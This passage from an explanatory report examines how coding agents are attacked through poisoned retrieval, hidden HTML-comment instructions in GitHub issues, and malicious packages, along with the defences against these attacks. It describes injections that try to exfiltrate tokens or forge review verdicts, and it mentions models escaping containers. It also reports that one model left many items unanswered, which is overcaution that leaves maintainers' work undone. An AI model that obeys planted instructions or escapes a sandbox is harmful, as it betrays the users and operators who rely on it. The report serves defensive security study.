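| matplotlib, `matplotlib_safe` (Python) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| seaborn, `seaborn_safe` (Python) | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
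| seaborn, `malware_seaborn` (Python) | 53.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| requests, `requstss` (Python) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper, `rsscraper` (Rust) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| moment, `tn-moment` (JavaScript) | 9.3% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 14.0% |

The abstract gives success rates of over 50% for matplotlib and seaborn. Among the commercial models, matplotlib exceeds 50% only on GPT-4o-mini, and seaborn only with the name `malware_seaborn`. That name succeeded more often than `seaborn_safe` on all four models in the table, although Ye and colleagues think that names containing words like "safe" work because models are more likely to choose packages that sound trustworthy. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which would fit a test of only 15 requests, so the difference may be chance. But the results show no clear sign that the meaning of the name affected the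 models' choices.

Misspelt names such as `requstss` mostly failed, probably because the models corrected them.

### How much documentation does ImportSnare need?

Ye and colleagues say that their attack can succeed with only 0.01% of the knowledge base poisoned. That is a percentage of all documents in the collection, most of which have nothing to do with the package. For matplotlib, it corresponds to about 3% of the documents that mention the library, and success began to rise at that level. For the 67.7% result, the researchers poisoned every matplotlib document that their sample requests retrieved, or 0.15% of the collection. On average, more than seven of the ten documents in the model's prompt were then poisoned.

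This is a much larger share of poisoned material than one bad function among three. Unsurprisingly, a model changes its recommendation when most of the manuals in its context contain the same one.

The main results also depend on the attacker correctly guessing which embedding model the victim's retriever uses, because the researchers optimised the meaningless strings on that same model. When they tested three other embedding models in the retriever, success with GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.2% to 12.9%, 0% and 0% for the planted replacement of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and from 36.0% to 30.2%, 15.1% and 1.2% for that of pandas, a library for working with tables of data. The researchers add that a re-ranker might weaken the attack further. Gadey and colleagues' functions all got past a re-ranker, but they were readable code that fitted the request and contained no meaningless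 strings.

As a defence, Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for suspicious content in the retrieved documents, in the full prompt and in the finished answer. Checking the full prompt worked reasonably well but took a lot of computation. Checking only the answer took less computation but caught less. Ordinary code scanners would be of little use, because the danger was inside the package and the generated programs themselves were about as good as those written from clean documentation.

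A list of approved packages would stop the attack, since `matplotlib_safe` wouldn't be on it. The researchers are reluctant to recommend one because models already favour a few famous libraries, and a strict list would make it even harder for new ones to find users. That drawback seems acceptable for a company that cares more about security than variety.

### Would poison on GitHub get that far?

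All three studies measured selection and following, two of the four steps from arrival to harm. Lin and colleagues bypassed arrival by putting the poison directly into the knowledge base, and Gadey and colleagues state that their attack works only if the victim takes in the affected source. Ye and colleagues expect planted documents to get past both human and automated screening, but they didn't test this with a real collection process.

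The results could change a great deal if they accounted for the chance that a planted function gets into a particular knowledge base. If that chance were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 19-point increase for CodeLlama would become about 0.2 points for the one request the function targeted. Nobody seems to have measured the true chance.

The difficulty of getting poisoned code into a collection must vary widely between systems. A collection that takes only popular repositories would exclude a new account's work unless the attacker got a change accepted by an established project. Removing near-duplicates could delete an altered copy of a well-known function, or delete the original and keep the copy. The knowledge base in two of the studies consists of functions from published security fixes, so an outsider would have to pass off a vulnerable function as a fix or persuade the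 operator to add another source. A filter that only checks whether code is complete and well formed would accept all 85 of Gadey and colleagues' functions.

Documentation servers offer attackers a shorter route. An attacker would have needed only to register a library and write some rules to exploit Context7, without having to attract a crawler or rank highly. Developers would still have had to look up the library.

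Ye and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no real attacks on retrieval-augmented code generation. PointGuard AI says nobody had confirmed any exploitation of the Context7 flaw when Noma Labs disclosed it. The Context Hub case was a researcher's demonstration. However, an attack that used vulnerable functions would be hard to recognise. An investigator who found the flaw in a finished program would need a record of what the system had retrieved months earlier, and the generated function might look like an ordinary programming mistake.

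## How often are these routes attacked in practice?

Experiments show what an attacker's text can do once it is in the context, but not how many attackers try this. Registries and security companies have counted malicious packages for years, but the first large count of text aimed at AI agents on GitHub appeared in November 2026.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but people don't see. An issue is a bug report or request, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. Almost anyone can submit either to a public project. Many projects run agents that label new issues, review pull requests or run commands on build servers, often with the project's credentials.

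The hidden text is nearly always in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but keeps in the raw text. A maintainer who opens the issue in her browser sees an ordinary bug report, but her agent also receives the comment.

About 95 million of the items make up the complete set of public issues and pull requests from June to September 2026. The rest, including all the comments, come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that has become incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection.

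### From 4.9 million items to 43 attacks

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, not counting standard markers from bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra | 13,141 |
| Not made up entirely of the project's own template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

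The template check compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and removed 7,890 items, or 60% of those the second model had kept. Many projects have templates for new issues and pull requests, with guidance for contributors in HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into every new item, so the guidance looks as if the contributor had hidden it there. Without this check, one line in a template asking AI agents to identify themselves would count once for every pull request and appear to come from a different person each time.

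They then examined all 5,251 remaining items by hand and rejected 2,970. Most of these were false positives, tests people ran on their own agents, or markers for programs that don't use AI. They classified a text as an attack if it was meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it.

The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual reviewers agreed on only 32 of them. They found another 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category, for a total of 43. The model's count was about 24 times the reviewers' total.

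Most of the 2,281 findings are harmless. In 1,519 of them, a project was coordinating its own agents, for example with a hidden note marking an issue as taken so that other agents would leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, including 43 requests for reviews in Japanese. A further 345 set limits or traps for agents.

The coordination notes could become a target. Their rate grew fivefold between June and September, and 47 of them record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they didn't test whether the programs that act on the markers check who posted them.

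### Who were the attackers after?

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. One account posted eleven of them on a single day, and without those the rate is about one in 4.5 million.

| Aim | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project tells the agent that looks for duplicates to expose an access token |
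| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Eleven bait issues tell any agent that takes them on to promote the author's projects |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A false note tells a Microsoft project's agent that the issue has already passed review |

One side job was an attempt to get harmful code into a program. The owner of a small game bot has a coding agent build features that players request. One player asked for a new command that would also secretly give him a million points, and he suggested disguising that part of the code.

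The attackers chose their targets carefully. In 24 cases they addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. In nine cases they named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which they must have looked up in the project's workflow files. Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a prominent project. Gemini CLI received four of the attacks, the latest in issue number 28,901. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one series, so roughly one in 7,000 of them was an attack, more than 400 times the average rate.

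Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an exploit works, and several of the targets pay for vulnerability reports. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

The census doesn't establish whether any attack succeeded. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, and on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack.

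Similar attacks have worked in demonstrations. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes how Novee Security used public GitHub issues to attack Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Depending on the product, the researchers could run code on a build server, steal credentials or manipulate a second agent. The vendors have released fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

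### Four READMEs in two million

Nakibly and Babo also searched the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found text aimed at AI in 107 of them and attacks in four. The four contain only two different texts, each of which appears in a repository and in a renamed copy of it.

One of the texts, added by the project's lead developer, told language models to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to run a long download and training process without asking the user to confirm. The researchers also checked 250,000 repositories created in one week of October, regardless of popularity, and found no attacks.

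Outsiders can't easily plant an attack in a project's README because the maintainers control it. An attacker can still publish his own repository, and he may not need to hide anything in it. The README in the AI Now Institute's demonstration openly recommended a script, so this census would have missed it.

Invisible Unicode characters were rare, appearing in 1,777 READMEs, almost always for legitimate reasons. Only one README used them to give visitors' agents an instruction, which was to praise a contributor's work.

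### Would the attacks have worked?

The researchers replayed all 43 attacks from issues and pull requests against five current models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker was targeting, with four simulated tools for running commands, opening files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls but didn't execute them. Each model processed every item twice, once unedited and once with the HTML comments removed.

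| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks. It followed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict, four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, and none of the side jobs. Nakibly and Babo note that small, fast models are a natural choice for agents that process every new issue, so the weakest model in the test may be the one most exposed to strangers.

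Opus gave no answer to about half the items, which stopped the attack but left the maintainer's task undone. It still gave no answer to six items after the researchers removed the hidden text.

No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was expected, since the comments contained the instructions, but it confirms that the visible text wasn't causing the harmful actions.

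The other four models had zeros, but each had only one try per attack, and zero in 43 independent tries would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Eleven of the attacks were the same bait issue, so the tries weren't independent and the true rate could be higher. Real agents may also use older models than these, or have safeguards that the replay lacked.

The replay also raises the possibility that the census missed some attacks. Luna did the first screening, and nobody reviewed the items it did not flag. The researchers instructed Luna to treat hidden text only as data, but any attack that caused Luna to classify it as harmless would be missing from the count.

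### What does the census leave out?

The census counts only hidden text, so it excludes instructions in the visible part of an issue. In issues, pull requests and comments, the researchers looked only for HTML comments. They didn't search source code, commit messages, packages or instruction files such as AGENTS.md. They would have missed a comment marked TODO in a pasted function, a renamed setting or a poisoned example. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum for GitHub and provide almost no evidence about pasting, file selection or retrieval.

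### How many packages are malicious?

Counts of malicious packages vary widely between organisations. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 7,197 malware advisories for npm in 2025, up 69% from 2024. For the same year, the security company Sonatype claimed 454,648 new malicious packages across several registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. AWS had identified 188,538 on npm by May 2026, but only 12 on PyPI. Differences this large must come partly from what each organisation looks for and how it counts.

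The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) keeps a shared collection of reports, but adding its total to the others would count many packages twice. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, more than half of the new npm reports in the collection each month came from GitHub. The collection also includes reports later withdrawn as mistaken.

Counts of malicious packages are more useful when reported with the number of packages examined. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detection system of the same name that checked everything uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The system flagged 144 packages, and human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day over 37 days on PyPI. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, examined six registries from February to August 2026, according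 to TechTargetジャパン's *npmやPyPIなどで悪性パッケージ約3万1000件 開発端末から秘密鍵を奪う手口* (2026), which reports about 31,000 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and other registries.

| Source | Malicious | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* | 113 | 64,348 | One in 570 |
| *One Detector Fits All* | About 92 | 91,949 | One in 1,000 |
| GMO Flatt Security | About 31,000 | About 19 million | One in 610 |

The rates are surprisingly close, given the different methods and registries. None of them includes malware that the detectors missed.

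These rates also depend on what counts as a package. PyPI gained just over 130,000 new projects in 2025 (PyPI, 2025), so the 64,348 uploads that *MalGuard* checked in 39 days must include many updates to existing projects. The rate would probably be several times higher if measured against new projects alone.

### Why can't the two rates be compared?

The rate for packages, one in 570, is almost 6,000 times the rate for issues, one in 3.3 million, but these rates don't measure relative danger. The package figure covers any kind of malware, while the census covers one way of hiding text from people. A malicious package harms nobody until someone installs it. An issue may reach an agent within seconds, or never if the project doesn't run one, and it does harm only if the model follows the text.

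A fairer comparison would have to estimate

expected harm = number of attacks × times each one arrives × chance that it works × damage when it does

The number of downloads varies widely between packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious PyPI packages, which were downloaded 39,420 times in three months, an average of 180 each.

EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes an analysis by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. On average, each compromised package had at least 1,300 times as many downloads as a package that an attacker had created from scratch.

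That ratio overstates the difference in harm because Databricks counted each package's downloads over a whole month, while a compromised version may be online for only minutes or hours, as with Tensorlake. Even so, a single package attack can do more harm than many unread issues. The Nx attack exposed secrets from 1,079 repositories. If one agent running Luna had processed each of the 43 GitHub attacks, about eight would have worked.

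Few malicious packages seem to be aimed specifically at AI. Databricks found that 1–4% of each month's malicious packages targeted AI developers' credentials. But malware that alters the settings of coding tools is still circulating. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four npm packages in September carried an unchanged copy of the Shai-Hulud worm from May.

### The evidence by route

In the table, "confirmed" means that somebody made a real attempt, whether or not it succeeded. For pasted snippets, file selection and retrieval, the evidence of deliberate attacks comes from experiments and demonstrations. As with package documentation, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

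| Route | Deliberate attacks | Main evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted snippets | Demonstrations only | Experiments with planted comments; insecure snippets also spread widely without an attacker | No measurement found |
| Files the assistant selects | Demonstration only | The renamed setting in Copilot | No measurement found |
| Installed packages, through code that runs | Confirmed | Nx, Shai-Hulud and Tensorlake | About one in 570 to one in 1,000 packages examined |
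| Installed packages, through documentation or comments | No confirmed case found | Nx gave AI tools a written request, but through a script | No measurement found |
| Package names that models invent | Malware confirmed under such names, but no infection traced to a model | Churilov found 25 of 2,282 invented names newly registered, at least one with malware | No measurement of installations found |
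| Other people's repositories, through hidden README text | Confirmed | Nakibly and Babo | Four in two million popular repositories |
| Other people's repositories, through settings and instruction files | Confirmed | The Miasma worm's configuration files; the AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder | 121 repositories affected by Miasma, but no overall rate found |
| Issues and pull requests, through hidden text | Confirmed | Nakibly and Babo | 43 in 142.7 million items |
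| Retrieval from public code or documentation | Demonstrations only | Poisoning experiments, Context7 and Context Hub | No measurement found |

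## Which checks stop external code, and what do they miss?

Packages have the longest record of real attacks, and the best-developed checks act before or during installation. The routes that work through a model have fewer checks, and researchers have tested most of those checks only in the laboratory.

### Pinning a version

Pinning a package means requesting one exact version instead of a range. A lockfile also pins indirect dependencies, but its hashes protect a project only if the package manager enforces them. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.4* that when a package did not match its stored hash during an ordinary installation, earlier versions of pnpm logged the mismatch, looked the package up again and replaced the stored hash with the new one. A mismatch now stops the installation.

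Pinning a package to an exact version is most useful when the package turns malicious after review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a script listed a Python package without a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or didn't exist. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it even though the script hadn't changed. Pinning would have prevented this with almost no effort.

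The benefit of pinning is less clear for a whole project. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of dependency changes in npm packages and GitHub projects. For projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning only the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates. About 26% of the GitHub projects in the data were that large.

They attribute this to the way npm chooses versions. Suppose the upload service pins imgkind at 2.4.1, but another of its packages needs 2.4.2 or later. npm can install both, and the second copy will be the newest version available. The pin then achieves nothing, and the extra copy may bring in more dependencies.

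A lockfile avoids this by pinning the whole dependency tree, but only for the application that owns it, because a package can't pass its lockfile on to the projects that install it. In another simulation, He and colleagues had 100 important packages pin their own dependencies, which cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on their whole pinned tree.

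The main drawback of pinning is that a project stays on old versions with known vulnerabilities. Coding agents worsen this because they recall version numbers from their training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode, another coding agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran each task three times and counted only runs in which the agent declared the expected package. Opus declared an outdated version in 29% of those runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

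More than half of these cases came from GitHub Actions, the reusable steps that GitHub's build servers run. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent declared an outdated npm or PyPI package, mostly because the usual install commands look up the newest release.

In all 30 runs, both agents wrote GitHub Actions tags such as `v4` from memory, and the tags were out of date. Tags are also a poor way to pin an action, because its owner can move them to different code. The blog Adventures in Nodeland says OpenAI traced its exposure to this spring's malicious Axios release to such a tag and the lack of a waiting period.

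Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks each dependency before an agent can add it to the project's list. If the version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use instead. With YUL, agents switched to the newest release in 91 of the 96 runs that involved an outdated version. YUL also blocked an invented package name when the agent's prompt included an instruction not to check the registry.

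### Blocking install scripts

Turning off install scripts does not stop code that runs on import. In July's attack on the AsyncAPI packages, the malicious code was in ordinary source files, and Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) notes that disabling the scripts did not protect against it.

The block also slows developers down, and OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* predicts that people with a deadline will start approving scripts by reflex, as they do with browser permission prompts. That seems likely, though the prediction is based on experience with other prompts, not on measurements of npm 12.

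### Waiting before a new release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager or update bot ignore releases younger than a set age. It works if somebody finds the malware and the registry removes it before the wait ends. Researchers detected the Tensorlake malware within about 11 minutes, so even a one-day wait should have kept it out.

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives its default wait as one day. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates, now waits at least three, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. npm has offered the setting since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, as Stéphane Robert's blog points out.

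Nobody has measured the effect of dependency cooldowns in a controlled study. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, whose blog post popularised the idea, looked at ten prominent attacks and estimated that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80–90%. A less favourable informal review of 21 incidents, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev), concludes that seven days would probably have blocked 11 of them and shortened the exposure in two more.

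The two reviews differ mainly in which attacks they include. The longer list includes cases such as SolarWinds, where the malicious code went unnoticed for about nine months. Both cover famous attacks, so neither shows how well waiting works against ordinary malware. Waiting would do little against slopsquatting if the attacker had registered the invented name months earlier.

Few projects used the cooldown setting before it became Dependabot's default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April. Most chose a seven-day cooldown, and many added the setting only because a security tool warned them that it was missing.

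### Does waiting hold back security fixes?

A wait on every release would also delay security fixes, so Dependabot exempts security updates. npm now warns when the wait blocks a fix that its security audit recommends, and developers can exclude particular packages from the wait.

These exceptions only work if somebody has announced the vulnerability. A maintainer may publish a fix without saying so, and an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article points out that language models make this comparison much faster. The same reader also warns that if maintainers could skip the wait by marking a release as urgent, anyone who had stolen a maintainer's account could do the same. Requiring a public advisory would make this harder, since an attacker wouldn't want to draw attention to the release.

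For most projects, an extra three days is probably small compared with their existing delay in updating dependencies. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. The extra wait matters much more to a team that installs fixes within hours because its software is exposed to the internet.

Waiting a few days before installing a new release also conflicts with tools like YUL, which require the newest one. If an attacker has just taken over a package and published a malicious release, YUL would block the older, safe version and direct the agent to the malicious one. Such a tool would be safer if it required the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for announced fixes.

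### Who finds the malware while everyone waits?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026), Cal Paterson argues that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to get hacked first, and calls those others "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers".

In a discussion thread that carlana opened about the essay, Woodruff accepts that waiting is a form of free-riding, but says the work falls on security companies with a financial interest in finding malware quickly. He says scanners detected the malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases. Those releases also harmed people, but detection didn't depend on there being victims.

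Woodruff's reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise in the package itself. It is weaker for code that stays inactive until it reaches a particular target or date, because scanners may find nothing and the waiting period may end before the code harms anyone.

Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and the real maintainer would get a notice of any release she hadn't made. The delay would also protect a developer who types `pip install litellm` outside her project, where the project's waiting period doesn't apply. The Debian operating system already holds packages for 2–10 days before they enter its testing version.

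npm now offers part of this. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) describes staged publishing, in which a release stays in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Since September, she can approve it only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But each project has to turn staging on for itself, so the people who install its packages can't rely on it.

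### What does a signed build record prove?

A signed build record, or provenance attestation, shows where somebody built a package and from which source code. npm's Trusted Publishing produces one as part of a release:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. A workflow file contains the steps for GitHub's build servers to run.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
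3. npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow publishes the package, and a public log stores a signed record of the repository and commit.

Maintainers no longer need a long-lived publishing token, the kind of credential the first Shai-Hulud worm stole. If a thief publishes a release from his own laptop, it won't have the usual provenance record. But that record doesn't show whether the source code was safe.

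An attack on September 9, 2026 took advantage of this. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the security company CloudSEK, reports that someone used the maintainer account of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an npm package for running an MCP server, for 105 minutes. The attacker could already push code to the project's main branch, possibly because malware had infected a developer's machine. They changed three lines so that any push would start the release workflow, and fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without supervision.

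The attacker's first release failed. The second contained a loader called GHAPPIER and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. The loader was a single line in a 99 KB file, and it led through several stages to a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The release came with a valid build record, which correctly named the attacker's commit.

GHAPPIER ran when somebody started the server, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have helped, but a one-day wait would have. A tool that relied on published warnings would have missed it, because neither GitHub's advisory database nor OSV, another public database, listed the release when CloudSEK reported on it 11 days later. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

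Several other attacks this year also produced valid records:

| Packages | How the attacker got into the release process |
|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Put malicious files in a shared build cache |
| Red Hat cloud services, June | Used a maintainer's account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches |
| AsyncAPI, July | Stole a bot's access token through a vulnerable workflow |
| Keyv, August | Took over the maintainer's GitHub account |
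| dforge-mcp, September | Used existing access to the main branch |

The Red Hat case comes from Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* and the Keyv case from SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. Investigators can still use these records to find the malicious commit, but developers can't use them to confirm that a release is safe to install.

### A repository name that somebody else could claim

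In October, the security company Bloom revealed a flaw in Trusted Publishing. npm identified the approved repository only by its name, although GitHub's token also contained permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could create one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package.

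The attacker didn't need to steal anything, and his release would have had a valid build record. The record would have listed his repository under the name npm expected, so a user who compared only names would not have noticed a problem.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The first successful release now ties the package to the repository's permanent identity, and an unused configuration expires after 48 hours. It is unclear from GitHub's statement whether the fix also covers configurations used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

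### Cleaning and labelling what enters the prompt

The simplest defense against text that does harm by influencing a model is for the assistant to remove hidden text before building the prompt. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, no model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. However, removing every comment would also disable the notes some projects use to coordinate their agents, and it has no effect on visible instructions.

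The operator of a knowledge base can limit it to chosen projects and scan each function before adding it. Storing each function's repository and commit would also let the operator delete everything from a source that turned out to be malicious. But isolated functions are harder to scan, because the scan doesn't include checks already made by the calling code.

Labelling text by provenance keeps the text but tells the model where it came from. An assistant could label imgkind's documentation as package text and the `save` function as retrieved code, then tell the model to treat both as information, not instructions. If the labels are ordinary text, an attacker can put a fake closing label in his comment and make the rest of it look like the developer's words. Adding a random marker to the labels for each request prevents him from guessing the closing label. Code that the developer pastes will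 still be labelled as the developer's, wherever it came from.

The YUL experiment offers some accidental evidence about labels. Claude Code identifies messages from a hook, such as YUL's, and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. Opus followed these messages without voicing suspicion. OpenCode presented the same messages as errors from the file-writing tool, and DeepSeek suspected a prompt injection in 11 runs, keeping the old version in two of them. The agents used different models, so the label may not be the only reason for the difference, but DeepSeek was right to be wary of an unexplained instruction in a tool's output.

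The same label could help an attacker. Some of this year's malware added its own hooks to Claude Code, and any message from those hooks would presumably also have the user's authority.

### Training a model to rank instructions

To train a model to rank instructions by source, developers typically create examples in which a tool result or document conflicts with the user's request, and reward the model for following the user. They also need examples in which external guidance is legitimate, or the model will learn to ignore useful README files.

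In recent tests on coding tasks by McCauley and colleagues and by Nakibly and Babo, the strongest models did well, but results were uneven overall. Attackers who can adapt their text and try again generally do better than the fixed attacks in such tests.

Ranking instructions also works only when the model can recognise a conflict, and the README in the AI Now Institute's attack contained none. A retrieved function that lacks a path check contains no instructions, and neither does a renamed setting. Better training against planted instructions may therefore do little to stop a model from imitating such code.

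A model that screens text more strictly may also reject legitimate text, as DeepSeek did with YUL's messages. A model that stops work whenever it finds something suspicious is safer, but an attacker could use this to keep a project's agent from doing anything.

### Checking the finished code

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can trace a file name from a visitor's request to the line that saves the file, regardless of who wrote the code or how it got there. But in Munir and colleagues' tests, the best single check missed about a third of the vulnerable outputs.

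The developer can write tests for the things her service must never do. For the upload handler, one test could send a file called `../../settings.py` and check that nothing appears outside `/srv/uploads`. Another could send a text file disguised as a PNG. These tests would catch a flaw whether it was copied from other code, came from a comment the model obeyed, or was the model's own mistake. But they cover only the flaws she thought of, and if the assistant that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may leave the same check out of both.

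Human review can find problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it takes time. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. At ten minutes each, reviewing 350 packages would take about 58 hours a month. A team could reserve human review for new dependencies, changes to the release process and code that handles untrusted input.

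### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox runs the agent and its commands in a separate environment, such as a container or virtual machine, with access only to chosen files and services. For the upload service, the sandbox might contain only the project folder from the developer's laptop. An install script can still run there, but it won't find her SSH keys, browser sessions or other projects.

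A sandbox works only if everything dangerous happens inside it. The GitSpawn attacks ran before any sandbox applied, and the Claude Code extension that attackers altered in October ran with the editor's own permissions. Capable models can also escape from containers, and Sharma and colleagues cite a study that measures how often frontier models do so.

Credentials need separate limits because an agent often has to use some of them. A thief can do much less with a token that can change only the upload service and expires after an hour than with one for the developer's whole account. The thief can still use it to damage that project, and GHAPPIER's attacker needed access to only one project.

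Network rules limit where a program can send data or fetch more code. But lists of permitted sites often include GitHub, where both the Nx and Keyv malware uploaded stolen data. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the payload arrived through DNS, so rules that cover only web traffic would have missed it. Stricter rules close these gaps but break more installations.

A hook can examine a command before it runs. Bagmar and Saraf designed one to check `pip install` commands, and it stopped 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, according to Sharma and colleagues. The hook doesn't check versions that an agent types directly into a project's list of dependencies.

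None of these limits removes a vulnerability from the program the agent writes. The sandbox stops the agent's commands from reaching the rest of the laptop, but the developer then copies the finished upload handler to a public server, along with its path traversal flaw. Any malicious package that runs on import is copied too, and on the server it may have access to the service's real credentials.

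The developer can also restrict the service to writing only in `/srv/uploads`. A crafted file name then can't overwrite the service's program or settings, but it might still overwrite another user's picture.

The table applies these checks to the upload service. A dash means that the check doesn't help with that case.

| What reaches the project | Before installation | Before the prompt | In the model | After generation | On execution |
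|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum helper with a comment against the file-type check | – | A label, if the tool recorded the paste | Ranking may help | Test with a disguised text file | – |
| Setting that a colleague renamed to cause a flaw | – | – | – | Test for that flaw | – |
| imgkind release with a malicious install script | Pin, script block or wait | – | – | – | Sandbox without her keys |
| imgkind release that runs malware on import | Pin or wait | – | – | – | Sandbox, and limits on the live server |
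| Malicious package under an invented name | Approved list, or a wait if the package is new | – | – | – | Sandbox |
| Cloned project with hostile settings | – | – | – | – | Disposable machine without her keys |
| Retrieved `save` function with path traversal | – | Filtering may remove it | – | Test with a crafted file name | Folder limits on the live server |
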